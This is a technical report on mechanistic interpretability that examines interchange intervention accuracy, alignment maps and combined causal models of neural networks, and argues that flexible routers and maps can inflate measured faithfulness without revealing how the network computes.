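# Penalizing Complexity in Mixtures of Interpretability Hypotheses

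## Testing whether a network runs a given algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Anyone who has the network's weights can trace every multiplication, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that an account at this level covers everything the network does and still leaves a human reader without understanding. Researchers therefore propose a simple algorithm as a coarser description of the network. They test it by altering the network's internal state and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

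Often no single algorithm passes the test. Researchers can then combine several into one explanation and specify which algorithm applies to which input. This mixture is more flexible than any of its parts, so it may fit better for that reason alone. Statisticians have long had methods for penalizing a hypothesis for its flexibility. This report builds on the test for a single algorithm to examine what happens when researchers apply those methods to explanations of neural networks.

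### Algorithms as causal models

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, took GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model from OpenAI, and fine-tuned it (i.e., trained it further) on prompts of the form "X+Y+Z=", where each letter stands for a whole number from 1 to 10. There are 1,000 such prompts, and the fine-tuned network solves the task perfectly. That leaves open how it does the sum. A person would probably add the first two numbers and then the third:

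P = X + Y
O = P + Z

These two lines are a small causal model. A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for each variable that computes it from the others. X, Y and Z are the inputs and O is the output. P is an intermediate variable, which the algorithm computes on the way to the output, and here it ranges from 2 to 20. A causal model proposed as a description of what the network computes is called a high-level algorithm. Rival algorithms are easy to write down, e.g., one with P = Y + Z and O = X + P, or one with P = X and O = P + Y + Z, which does all the addition in the last step.

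One rival has a special place:

P = X + Y + Z
O = P

The intermediate variable is now the answer itself, so the algorithm has no intermediate step that could be wrong. Someone who proposes it claims only that the network somehow gets the sum right. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model.

On each of the 1,000 prompts, these algorithms all give the same output, so input-output tests can't tell them apart. They differ in what would happen if P took a value that did not come from the prompt.

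### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention creates that situation. The experimenter runs one input, the base, but sets the intermediate variable to the value it has on another input, the source. In a post on the method, Stanford AI Lab uses (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. The first algorithm above computes P = 4 and O = 9 on the base, and P = 9 and O = 15 on the source. Setting P to 9 and leaving the rest of the base unchanged makes the output 9 + 5 = 14, which is not the correct sum for either input.

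To make the matching intervention on the network, the experimenter runs it on the source and records the part of the internal state that supposedly carries P. The experimenter then runs the network on the base, overwrites that part with the recording, and lets the remaining layers finish. An output of 14 is evidence that the part carries X + Y. An output of 9 would suggest that the part has no influence on the answer, and 15 that it carries the whole sum. An output of 11 would point to Y alone (1 + 5 + 5). An output of 12 would be ambiguous, because it results both from a part that carries only X (4 + 3 + 5) and from a part that carries Y + Z (1 + 11).

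A single swap is therefore weak evidence that the network runs the algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which also uses the addition of three numbers as its example, requires agreement for every pair of base and source. If the algorithm and the network agree on all such interventions, for all the variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This test is stricter than probing, which trains a small classifier to read a quantity off the internal state. A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, whereas an interchange intervention detects only information that affects the output.

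### Interchange intervention accuracy

Complete agreement is rare outside simple tasks, so researchers count how often the two agree. Let D be a set of pairs of a base b and a source s. Write A for the algorithm and N for the network, with the subscript P←s for the replacement of P, or of the part that carries it, by its value on the source. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{P\leftarrow s}(b)=A_{P\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

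where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they are not. With 1,000 prompts there are a million ordered pairs to draw on. This remains the usual measure of faithfulness, i.e., of how well the algorithm matches what goes on inside the network, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) defines it in the same way.

The formula uses only outputs, so accidental matches count as much as any others. If the overwritten part has no influence, the network outputs the base's own sum, which matches the prediction whenever X + Y is the same in base and source. This happens in 6.7% of the million pairs. A part that carries only X would score 10% for the hypothesis that it carries X + Y, because Y is the same in one pair out of ten. In a task with true-or-false answers, the score from accidental agreement is higher, around 50%, so a score of 60% there is a much weaker result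 than in addition.

The choice of D also matters. Geiger et al. (2025) define IIA relative to a probability distribution over interventions and note that it reduces to ordinary accuracy if base and source are always the same input. All the algorithms above would then score 100%.

The trivial model scores 100% under much weaker conditions. Overwriting the entire state at some layer with the state from the source input makes the network finish the computation it began on the source, so it outputs the source's sum, as the trivial model predicts. Overwriting part of the state has the same effect if that part contains enough information to determine the answer. Pîslar and colleagues found perfect IIA for the trivial model at every layer of their network.

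### The alignment map

In practice, the experimenter has to find which part of the network to overwrite, which the discussion so far has treated as known. In the addition task, the state of GPT-2 small after any one layer consists of 768 numbers for each of the six tokens (the pieces the model divides the prompt into), or 4,608 numbers in all. The alignment map is the function that specifies which part of this state carries which variable of the algorithm.

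Early studies tested groups of neurons. There are many groups to test, and a network may also spread a quantity over many neurons, each of which carries something else as well. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A network with two hidden neurons computes the logical AND of two inputs without error, but its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries a mixture of both. Replacing one neuron's value with its value from another input can therefore produce an output that contradicts the algorithm. If the axes are rotated back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is the first input and the second coordinate is the second input, so the network does run the algorithm.

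Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of that paper, learns such a rotation. The researcher picks a layer and a number of dimensions k. A matrix R with k perpendicular rows of unit length then singles out k directions in the state, i.e., a subspace. If the network's state is $h_b$ on the base and $h_s$ on the source, the intervention replaces $h_b$ by

$$h_b + R^{\top}(R\,h_s - R\,h_b)$$

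The new state has the source's values along the k directions and the base's values everywhere else. The network finishes its run from this state, and a loss function measures how far its output is from the algorithm's prediction. Gradient descent then changes R slightly to reduce the loss, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. The procedure repeats over many pairs.

The score can depend heavily on the search method. One task in the 2023 paper is to decide whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. For the algorithm that first checks each pair and then compares the results, a brute-force search through groups of neurons reached an IIA of 0.60, and the best alignment restricted to individual neurons reached 0.73. DAS reached 1.00 in its best setting, with the same trained network and algorithm.

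An IIA obtained this way therefore scores an algorithm together with a map that researchers have fitted to raise that score. In the addition study, Pîslar and colleagues trained a separate map for each algorithm at each layer, on 256,000 examples, with k as high as 256. Choosing a 256-dimensional subspace of a 4,608-dimensional state requires setting about 1.1 million numbers, slightly more than the number of prompt pairs. This comparison is of limited use, because the frozen network restricts what any rotation can achieve. Geiger and colleagues tested this on untrained networks with random weights and found that DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

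Anything fitted to data can overfit, meaning that it matches accidents of the sample that will not recur. Grünwald gives the standard example in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass exactly through any n points, but it typically misses new points from the same source by a wide margin. A simpler curve with some error on the old points typically fits the new ones better.

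The first precaution is to compute IIA on pairs not used to fit the map. The tables in the 2023 paper give IIA on the training data, from the best of three runs, while *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) trains the map on one set of interventions and measures IIA on another. Testing on new pairs can show that a map has memorised its training sample, but it is less useful for detecting a map flexible enough to fit many different algorithms. This problem is especially serious for non-linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports perfect alignments with such maps in most of its runs on one language model.

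### What an IIA of 70% means

Suppose the map is sound and the algorithm scores 70%. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether to call this analysis mostly successful, or whether the algorithm could be a thoroughly misleading description of the network. We can't tell from the score alone, because an average doesn't show which pairs failed.

The algorithm may be right for some inputs and wrong for others. Even then, an IIA of 70% need not mean that it is right for 70% of inputs, because each intervention involves two of them. Suppose the network adds X and Y first on a share q of prompts, and a swap succeeds only when it does so on both the base and the source. IIA will then be about q², ignoring swaps that succeed by accident, so a score of 70% corresponds to about 84% of prompts. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a real case of uneven success in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct,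 a small language model from Google, a text describing ten groups of items and asked it about one group. The hypothesis that the model retrieves the answer by the group's position in the text held up well for groups near the beginning and end, but poorly for those in the middle.

The algorithm may also be wrong about every input, though the error seldom shows. Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes close to this. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate a formula of the form "(A and B) or C", where each statement is true half the time. The hypothesis that a certain location in layer 7 carries the truth value of the whole formula had an IIA of about 0.78. Closer study indicated that the location tracks only C.

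A short calculation shows how the wrong hypothesis can score so well. Assume that A, B and C are independent and that the place carries only C. If C is true in the source, which happens in half of all pairs, the formula is true both in the prediction and in the network. If C is false in the source, the two agree whenever "A and B" has the same truth value in base and source, which happens in 10 cases out of 16. The expected IIA is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 10/16, or about 0.81. A place that never carried the formula's truth value would be expected to produce nearly all of the observed score.

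The more generous reading also fits these data. On three quarters of the inputs, "A and B" is false and the whole formula has the same truth value as C, so no swap between two such inputs can distinguish a place that carries the formula from one that carries C. One researcher could report a hypothesis that is right on 75% of inputs, and another could report a hypothesis that mistakes one quantity for another throughout, without either misreading the experiment.

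The same difficulty arises in most layers of the addition network. Pîslar and colleagues could locate X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4, and only the total at layer 11. In between, every algorithm except the trivial model had a middling IIA. P = X + Y did better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has processed X but not Z when it reaches Y. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs in these layers, so they combined several algorithms into one model. The middling averages fit this conclusion, but they would look much the same if the network represented a single quantity imprecisely on every input.

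## Combining several algorithms into one explanation

A combined model joins several high-level algorithms into one explanation of a network. A router determines how much each algorithm counts for a given input. In the hard form, the router assigns each input to exactly one algorithm. In the weighted form, all the algorithms contribute to every prediction, and the router sets their weights.

Mixture-of-experts networks, a common design for large language models, also have a router, a trained component that sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks (the experts). Anyone with the weights can look up which experts processed a token. The router of a combined model, by contrast, is part of the researcher's hypothesis and may not correspond to anything in the network. GPT-2 small has no experts but might still add three numbers in a different order on different prompts, while a network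 with many experts might use the same order on all of them.

### One algorithm for each input

Pîslar and colleagues define the hard form exactly. They start from k algorithms with the same inputs and outputs but separate intermediate variables, and from a partition of the inputs into k cells, Δ₁ to Δₖ. The combined model has the intermediate variables of all k algorithms. If V is a variable of algorithm j, where it follows the rule $F^{j}_V$, its rule in the combined model is

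$$F^{*}_V=\begin{cases}F^{j}_V & \text{if the input is in }\Delta_j\\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where ∅ is a null value that marks the variable as inactive. The output follows the rule of whichever algorithm is active.

One example for the addition task splits the prompts by the size of X. If X is at most 3, the network adds X and Y first. If X is 4, 5 or 6, it adds Y and Z first. For larger X, the trivial model applies. On the prompt "2+5+4=", X is 2, so the variable for X + Y is 7, the other two intermediate variables are null, and the output is 7 + 4 = 11.

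The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs outside the trivial model's cell:

$$\text{strength}=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{trivial}}|}{|\text{all inputs}|}$$

In the example it is 60%. The trivial model alone has perfect IIA but zero strength, while P = X + Y alone has full strength but middling IIA in most layers. Pîslar and colleagues combine algorithms to get more strength at the same IIA.

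The definition gives no usable prediction for a swap between two cells. If the source has X = 5, its variable for X + Y is null, and swapping that null into a base with X = 2 leaves no value to add Z to. Pîslar and colleagues score only swaps within a cell. With the example's cells of 300, 300 and 400 prompts, this excludes about two thirds of the million pairs.

### Finding the partition

Pîslar and colleagues keep the alignment map that they trained for each algorithm on its own, so only the partition remains to be chosen. For each algorithm they build an evaluation graph, in which every input is a node. Two inputs allow two interchange interventions, since either can be the base. The edge between them has weight 1 if the algorithm predicts both outcomes correctly, 0.5 if it predicts one, and 0 if it predicts neither. The IIA on a set S of inputs is then the average edge weight within S:

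$$\mathrm{IIA}(S)=\frac{2}{|S|\,(|S|-1)}\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S} w(i,j)$$

For 1,000 prompts, each graph summarises 999,000 interventions. The researcher sets a faithfulness threshold λ, and a greedy search looks for large cells that meet it:

1. For each algorithm, sort the unassigned inputs by their number of connections in its graph, highest first.
2. Go down the list and add each input to the algorithm's candidate set, unless this would push the IIA of the set below λ.
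3. Turn the largest candidate set into a cell for its algorithm.
4. Remove these inputs from all the graphs and start again. When no algorithm can take any more inputs, give the rest to the trivial model.

The appendix gives an example with eight inputs, two algorithms and λ = 0.4. One algorithm gets five inputs, with an IIA of 0.45. The other has no edges among the remaining three, so those go to the trivial model. The strength is therefore 5/8, or about 62%.

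The greedy search may not find the largest possible cells. At λ = 1, every pair in a cell must have weight 1, which makes the cell a clique in graph theory terms. Li and colleagues note that finding the largest clique is generally NP-hard (no fast method is known). Below λ = 1, the threshold applies to an average, so a cell can contain inputs on which the algorithm always fails. For example, a cell of 100 inputs can reach an average of 0.9 even if every swap involving five of them fails.

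### What the partitions covered

The first experiment used layer 7 of the addition network and all 1,000 prompts. At thresholds of 0.9 and above, combinations covered more prompts than their members did alone. For example, pairing P = X + Y with P = X or P = Y helped, as did pairing P = Y + Z with P = Z. The combination of all the candidates was the strongest. At a threshold of 0.8, combinations no longer had an advantage.

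For the second experiment, Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate formulas of the form OP₁(OP₂(X) B OP₃(Y)). X and Y are true or false, B is "and" or "or", and each OP either negates what follows or leaves it unchanged, so there are 64 possible inputs. One natural algorithm works from the inside out and first computes X′ = OP₂(X). Another uses De Morgan's laws to move the outer operator inside the brackets, so it computes V = OP₁(OP₂(X)). For example, "not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)". Each candidate had one intermediate variable, such as X, OP₂, X′ or V.

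At layer 10 with λ = 1, no single candidate covered more than half of the inputs. X′ combined with either X or OP₂ covered 75%, and OP₂ combined with V covered 88%. At λ = 0.8, every candidate covered all 64 inputs on its own, so this threshold could not distinguish between them.

Some of the improvement is automatic, so only the size of the gain can be evidence. The first cell is the largest set that any single candidate can obtain, and later rounds only add to it, so under this search a combination is never weaker than its best member.

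Pîslar and colleagues also choose the partition and score it on the same interventions. They compute the reported strength and IIA from the evaluation graphs used in the search, with no separate set of swaps held out for testing. For the Boolean task, the alignment maps add to the problem. They were trained on 4,096 examples, which is the number of ordered pairs of 64 inputs, so their training probably included many of the swaps later used to score them. The addition maps were trained on at most about a quarter of the possible pairs.

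Apart from the threshold λ, nothing in the procedure penalizes flexibility, such as adding a second or third algorithm or using a cell with an irregular shape. The example with the size of X has a routing rule, i.e., a general condition on inputs. The greedy search instead produces a routing table, which lists inputs one by one, and Pîslar and colleagues give no condition that would separate the resulting cells. With two algorithms and the trivial model, there are 3⁶⁴ (about 3 × 10³⁰) ways to fill in the table for the Boolean task, while each evaluation graph has only 2,016 pairs of inputs. The paper has no noise baseline to show what coverage the same search would reach if the algorithms' successes were distributed randomly over the inputs.

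The Boolean results look even weaker when compared with a case without randomness. Suppose again that the overwritten part had no influence on the answer. In half of the 64 formulas, the value of X makes no difference because the rest of the formula settles the answer (as in "X and Y" when Y is false). For any swap of X, OP₂, X′ or V among these 32 inputs, the algorithm predicts an unchanged answer, and overwriting a part with no influence does leave the answer unchanged. A single algorithm would therefore cover 50% of the inputs with perfect faithfulness. A second algorithm could cover the 16 of the remaining 32 inputs on which its own variable has the same value, since swapping equal values changes nothing. Together they would cover 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%.

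Pîslar and colleagues report these same percentages for X′ with X or OP₂. The real locations are probably not idle, because the candidates reached an IIA of at least 0.8 on all inputs and an idle part would reach about 0.75. Still, 75% coverage is no evidence that the network switches between two algorithms. The 88% for OP₂ and V is better evidence, because it covers eight more inputs. In the addition task, an idle part could cover only 10% of the prompts with P = X + Y (the 100 prompts on which X + Y is 11), so a large perfectly faithful cell would be stronger evidence there.

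Li and colleagues tightened the method in 2026. They draw an edge only if both swaps succeed, require 98% of the possible edges within a cell, and start the search from each of the ten best-connected inputs. They also train a classifier to predict the cell of unseen inputs. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, they looked for a subspace that carries the language people speak in a given city. The best one had an IIA of only 14.3%, but the search still found a cell of English-speaking cities and a cell of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Swaps between cells matter here because a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English" even if the subspace carries nothing. Li and colleagues inferred from the failures between cells that the subspace does not represent language in general.

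### Several algorithms at once

A hard partition assumes that one algorithm at a time determines the answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied a task in which several seem to act together. A language model reads a list such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and then answers a question such as "What does Tim love?" They considered three algorithms for finding the answer:

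- The positional mechanism stores the place of the relevant group in the list (here the fourth) and returns the item found there.
- The lexical mechanism stores the name in the question, Tim, and returns the item that goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, tea, and returns that word if it occurs in the text.

The reflexive mechanism is needed for the question "Who loves tea?", though it can look redundant for others. When the model reads "Tim", it has not yet reached "tea" and can't attach it to that name. An earlier step has to find the answer and pass on a pointer to it.

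All three mechanisms give the same answer on an ordinary prompt. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the list above as the base. In the source, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They copied the last token's entire state from source to base, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, so they needed no trained alignment map. After this change, the positional mechanism predicts "jam" (the second item in the base), the lexical mechanism "ale" (what Ann loves in the base) and the reflexive mechanism "pie" (the answer in the source).

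The copied state might contain the finished answer "pie" rather than a pointer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the source's answer with "cod", which doesn't occur in the base. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the state at the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it one layer later. This is consistent with the state at the earlier layer containing a pointer that the model has not yet followed.

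With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle, and many of the others came from neighbouring positions. This pattern recurred in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Li and colleagues later saw the same weakness in the middle with ten groups.

### The weighted formula and its fit

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote the three mechanisms into one formula. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point after the swap. Group i receives the score

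$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, which lets the positional mechanism favour nearby groups as well. Its width is a quadratic function of the position:

$$\sigma(i_P)=\alpha\,(i_P/n)^2+\beta\,(i_P/n)+\gamma$$

The other two terms each raise the score of a single group, by an amount that depends on that group's position. A softmax then turns the scores into a predicted probability distribution over the n groups. For n = 20, there are 44 numbers to learn: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, one positional weight, and α, β and γ.

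For each of the 20³ = 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interventions and averaged the network's output probabilities into one distribution. They used 70% of these distributions to fit the formula, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Their measure of fit, Jensen-Shannon similarity, is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for ones that don't overlap. The scores below are for Gemma-2-2B on questions about people, musical genres and instruments, with a separate fit for each position of the answer within its group of three.

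| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, one exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

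The average score is 0.95 for the full mixture, 0.44 for the previously prevailing view (the positional mechanism with all its probability on one place), and 0.50 for a uniform guess. Because a uniform guess already scores 0.50, a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of answers.

The comparison with the earlier view also makes the mixture look better than it should. The positional hypothesis scores poorly when it puts all the probability on one place, because the measure penalizes every near miss. With the probability spread in a bell curve, the positional mechanism alone averages 0.76 and needs only four learned numbers. About three fifths of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 therefore comes from spreading out one mechanism's prediction, and the rest comes from adding two more mechanisms.

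How much each added mechanism contributes depends on the answer's position in its group. Removing all 20 lexical weights lowers the score by 0.19 when the answer comes last, but by only 0.01 when it comes first. Removing the 20 reflexive weights lowers the score by 0.26 when the answer comes first and by 0.02 when it comes last.

Overfitting is less of a worry here than with the hard partitions. The formula has 44 free parameters, fitted to 5,600 training distributions over 20 groups, and the test distributions were held out. But the test covers only new combinations of positions that appeared in training. Each lexical weight applies to 400 of the 8,000 combinations, so the training data almost certainly include examples for every weight. Gur-Arieh and colleagues refitted the formula for a second task and a second model, with scores between 0.92 and 0.95. This shows that the formula's form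 carries over, but not whether its weights do. They also found that the lexical mechanism loses influence relative to the others when filler text separates the groups.

Averaging also hides whether the mechanisms act together on each input, as the weighted form implies. Suppose the model answers "jam" with certainty on half of the 150 prompts for some combination and "ale" with certainty on the other half. The average distribution is the same as if the model had given each answer 50% probability on every prompt. A good fit to the averages therefore doesn't rule out a hard partition within each set of 150 prompts.

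*Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) provides independent evidence that the mix reflects something about the networks. They ran the same kind of swap on 22 models and 29 tasks and counted which mechanism predicted each answer. The positional mechanism had the largest share in all 13 models that use rotary position embedding, a common way to encode token order, throughout the network. In the other nine, which vary the encoding between layers, the lexical or the reflexive mechanism always had the largest share. In models trained under matched conditions, the ratio of positional to other answers similarly fell from 0.30 to 0.14 when the encoding was removed from some layers. The shares are counts and involve no fitted weights, so a flexible formula can't have produced the pattern.

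Other mixtures include mechanisms that don't improve their scores. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar formula to the choice of "he", "she" or "they" for a person mentioned earlier in a text. Its three mechanisms are the pronoun the text gave that person (group binding), the most recent pronoun, and the stereotype for the person's occupation. Across ten models, the mixture reached similarities between 0.915 and 0.995. Dropping group binding left the score unchanged in two models and raised it in two others. In OLMo-2-13B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, removing it raised the score from 0.953 to 0.975, and group binding alone scored 0.959, slightly more than all three together.

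The full formula reduces to each of the smaller ones when some of its weights are zero, so with the best possible weights it would fit the same data at least as well as they do. Its lower score means either that training did not reach those weights or that they fit the training data better than the data used for scoring. In either case, the extra mechanism made the explanation longer and the predictions worse, which the full mixture's similarity score of 0.953 did not show.

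## How flexibility produces fit without insight

A combined model can fit a network well even if the network runs none of the model's algorithms. The researcher chooses the router, the alignment maps and the list of candidate algorithms, and can base each choice on the same interventions that are later used to measure the fit.

### A router that can send any input anywhere

The case against trusting the router's fit has three premises:

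1. The router may send any input to any algorithm.
2. Researchers choose the partition by looking at the outcomes that score it, as Pîslar and colleagues did.
3. Another candidate algorithm never lowers the best available score, because the router can leave its cell empty. (A greedy search may still do worse with more candidates, if the new one takes a large first cell and breaks up several others that would have covered more.)

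The score can therefore rise with every added candidate, even if the network uses none of them. The possible increase depends on how much freedom the router actually has.

Suppose first that researchers could test each input on its own. Take K unrelated algorithms, each of which happens to be right on any given input with probability p. The router picks an algorithm that is right wherever there is one, so it fails only if all K are wrong. The share of inputs it gets right is

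$$1-(1-p)^K$$

In a task with true-or-false answers, guessing gives p = 0.5. One algorithm is right on 50% of inputs, two cover 75%, and four cover 94%, although none of them describes the network. With p = 0.1, which is closer to the rate of accidental matches in the addition task, four algorithms cover only 34%.

The formula assumes that the algorithms succeed independently, but real candidates don't. For example, P = X and P = X + Y make the same prediction for every swap in which base and source have the same Y. Four algorithms that are correct on the same half of the inputs give the router no more accuracy than one of them would, while two that are correct on opposite halves let it reach 100%.

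### How pairs of inputs limit the router

A good objection to this calculation is that an interchange intervention involves two inputs, so the router can't place each input independently. An input has to succeed in swaps with every other input in its cell. A cell of 40 inputs contains 780 pairs, and at a faithfulness threshold of λ = 1, every pair must succeed in both directions.

This constraint only works for large cells. A cell with one input has no other input to swap with, so it passes automatically. A combined model with a separate algorithm for every input would therefore have full strength and perfect IIA on any network.

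For larger cells, a noise baseline gives an idea of how much the pairs restrict the router. Suppose that an algorithm's successes were scattered at random, so that each pair of inputs succeeds in both directions with probability p, independently of all other pairs. Among n inputs there are $\binom{n}{k}$ sets of size k. Each contains k(k−1)/2 pairs, which all have to succeed. The expected number of perfectly consistent sets of size k is therefore

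$$\binom{n}{k}\,p^{\,k(k-1)/2}$$

The exponent grows with the square of k, so the expected number eventually drops below 1. The largest k for which the expected number still exceeds 1 is a rough estimate of the largest perfectly faithful cell that noise alone would produce. The table gives this estimate for the Boolean task (64 inputs) and the addition task (1,000 inputs). Each pair involves two swaps, so the second column gives √p, the IIA that corresponds to p if the swaps are independent.

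| Chance that a pair succeeds (p) | Corresponding IIA | Largest set among 64 inputs | Largest set among 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 13 (20%) | 26 (2.6%) |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 18 (28%) | 38 (3.8%) |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 28 (44%) | 69 (6.9%) |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 40 (63%) | 119 (12%) |

The objection largely holds with 1,000 inputs but largely fails with 64. With 1,000 inputs and p = 0.7, four unrelated algorithms with a cell each would cover only about 10% of the inputs. With 64 inputs and p = 0.8, one algorithm could cover 18 inputs, a second about 16 of the remaining 46, and a third about 13 of the remaining 30. Together, these three unrelated algorithms would account for 73% of the inputs with perfect faithfulness.

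A threshold below 1 lets the router use larger cells. If each swap succeeds with probability 0.85 and the threshold is 0.9, a similar calculation puts the largest acceptable cell at about 50 inputs when there are 64 in total, and about 220 when there are 1,000.

These figures illustrate scale and are not a published result. They could be too high or too low. An expected number above 1 doesn't guarantee that such a set exists, and for 40 of 64 inputs at p = 0.95 the expected number is only 1.06. A greedy search also tends to stop before it finds the largest set, so a fair comparison would run the same search on randomly scattered successes.

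The more serious problem is that real errors have structure. An idle location in the Boolean network has an IIA of about 0.75. If its failures were scattered independently, its largest perfectly faithful cell would contain about 9 inputs. Instead, that cell would contain the 32 formulas in which the value of X makes no difference. This is far above the noise baseline, yet the cell reveals nothing about how the network computes the answer. A result therefore has to do more than beat noise to be good evidence for an algorithm.

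A network that has learned nothing is a control with more realistic structure. If the same procedure also finds the algorithm there, the fit comes from the procedure. Researchers have tried this control with alignment maps.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

The table takes p as given, but in practice researchers train an alignment map to raise it. For 64 inputs, raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 more than doubles the size of the largest set, so a flexible map also gives the router larger sets to choose from.

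With no limit on the map, fit becomes automatic. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some alignment map makes every interchange intervention come out as the algorithm predicts. The map may be non-linear, but it must be one-to-one, so that researchers can translate each state back into the network's own terms after the swap. The assumptions are:

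1. The possible inputs are countable, i.e., one could list them one after another. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same internal state at any layer.
3. At every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
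5. The network solves the task.

None of these requires the network to compute anything like the algorithm's intermediate variables. The paper argues that all five are reasonable for modern language models, though a network with a very large vocabulary may be unable to produce some outputs, which would violate the third.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not, the map can re-encode each state so that every coordinate identifies the whole state. One coordinate can then stand for P, since anything that identifies the input also determines X + Y. A swap replaces this coordinate with its value on the source, while the leftover coordinate still identifies the base. This combination doesn't occur in normal operation, so the map can translate it into any unused network state. The proof picks one from which the network produces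 the output the algorithm predicts.

In the earlier example with base (1, 3, 5) and source (4, 5, 6), the hypothesis P = X + Y predicts 14, and the map translates the swapped state into one that makes the network output 14. The hypothesis P = X predicts 12, and another map would translate the swapped state into one that makes the network output 12. The map works as a lookup table with an entry for every combination of base and source, so the need to succeed on pairs, which restricts the router, does not restrict the map.

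A perfect map exists, but training might not find it. The paper therefore measures the IIA of trained non-linear maps of increasing size on interventions held out from training. One test used a network with three layers of 16 neurons and the task from the first section, deciding whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. Even when the network was untrained, with random weights, the largest map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, compared with 50% for guessing.

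Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to evaluate "(A and B) or (B and C)", where A, B and C each compare two vectors. A network can compute the two brackets separately and join them, or use the equivalent "B and (A or C)". The researchers trained a network to compute the two brackets in its second layer. With a linear map, the correct algorithm had a perfect IIA at that layer and the rival had about 0.75. With a non-linear map the difference almost disappeared, so the test was little help in identifying the network's algorithm. A second network, trained to use the other algorithm, showed the same pattern, and its rival had an IIA of about 0.65 under a linear map.

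In practice, trained maps can fall short of the perfect IIA that the theorem would lead us to expect. In the task with two pairs of objects, one hypothesis was that the network copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The map couldn't get above 55% even on its training data when trained on 1.28 million interventions, but it got above 99% when trained on only 1,000, so it could memorise a small sample but not a large one. Pîslar and colleagues used 4,096 examples for each Boolean map, which is few by this standard, though their rotations are much less flexible than these non-linear maps.

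### Random language models and new names

The most striking results come from Pythia, a family of small language models released with checkpoints from throughout training. The task is to complete sentences such as "Ann and Joe found a key. Joe gave it to", where the answer is Ann. The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second.

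*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports near-perfect IIA for this algorithm in randomly initialised models of all four sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learn the task, and the largest starts to learn it only around training step 3,000. Yet an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA on the largest model at every checkpoint. When the researchers repeated the test with five differently seeded versions of this model, they found no good map for one of them.

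The test sentences in these experiments were new, but the names in them had also appeared in training. When the researchers used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map still did reasonably well. The map for the random model had apparently learned what to output for particular names, which did not help with new ones.

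This makes the finding less alarming than the perfect scores on random networks suggest. The map had learned something tied to the training names, and a test with new names revealed this. New sentences with the old names had not, so the kind of novelty matters. An equivalent test for a router would check whether it predicts the right algorithm for inputs that were not used to choose the partition.

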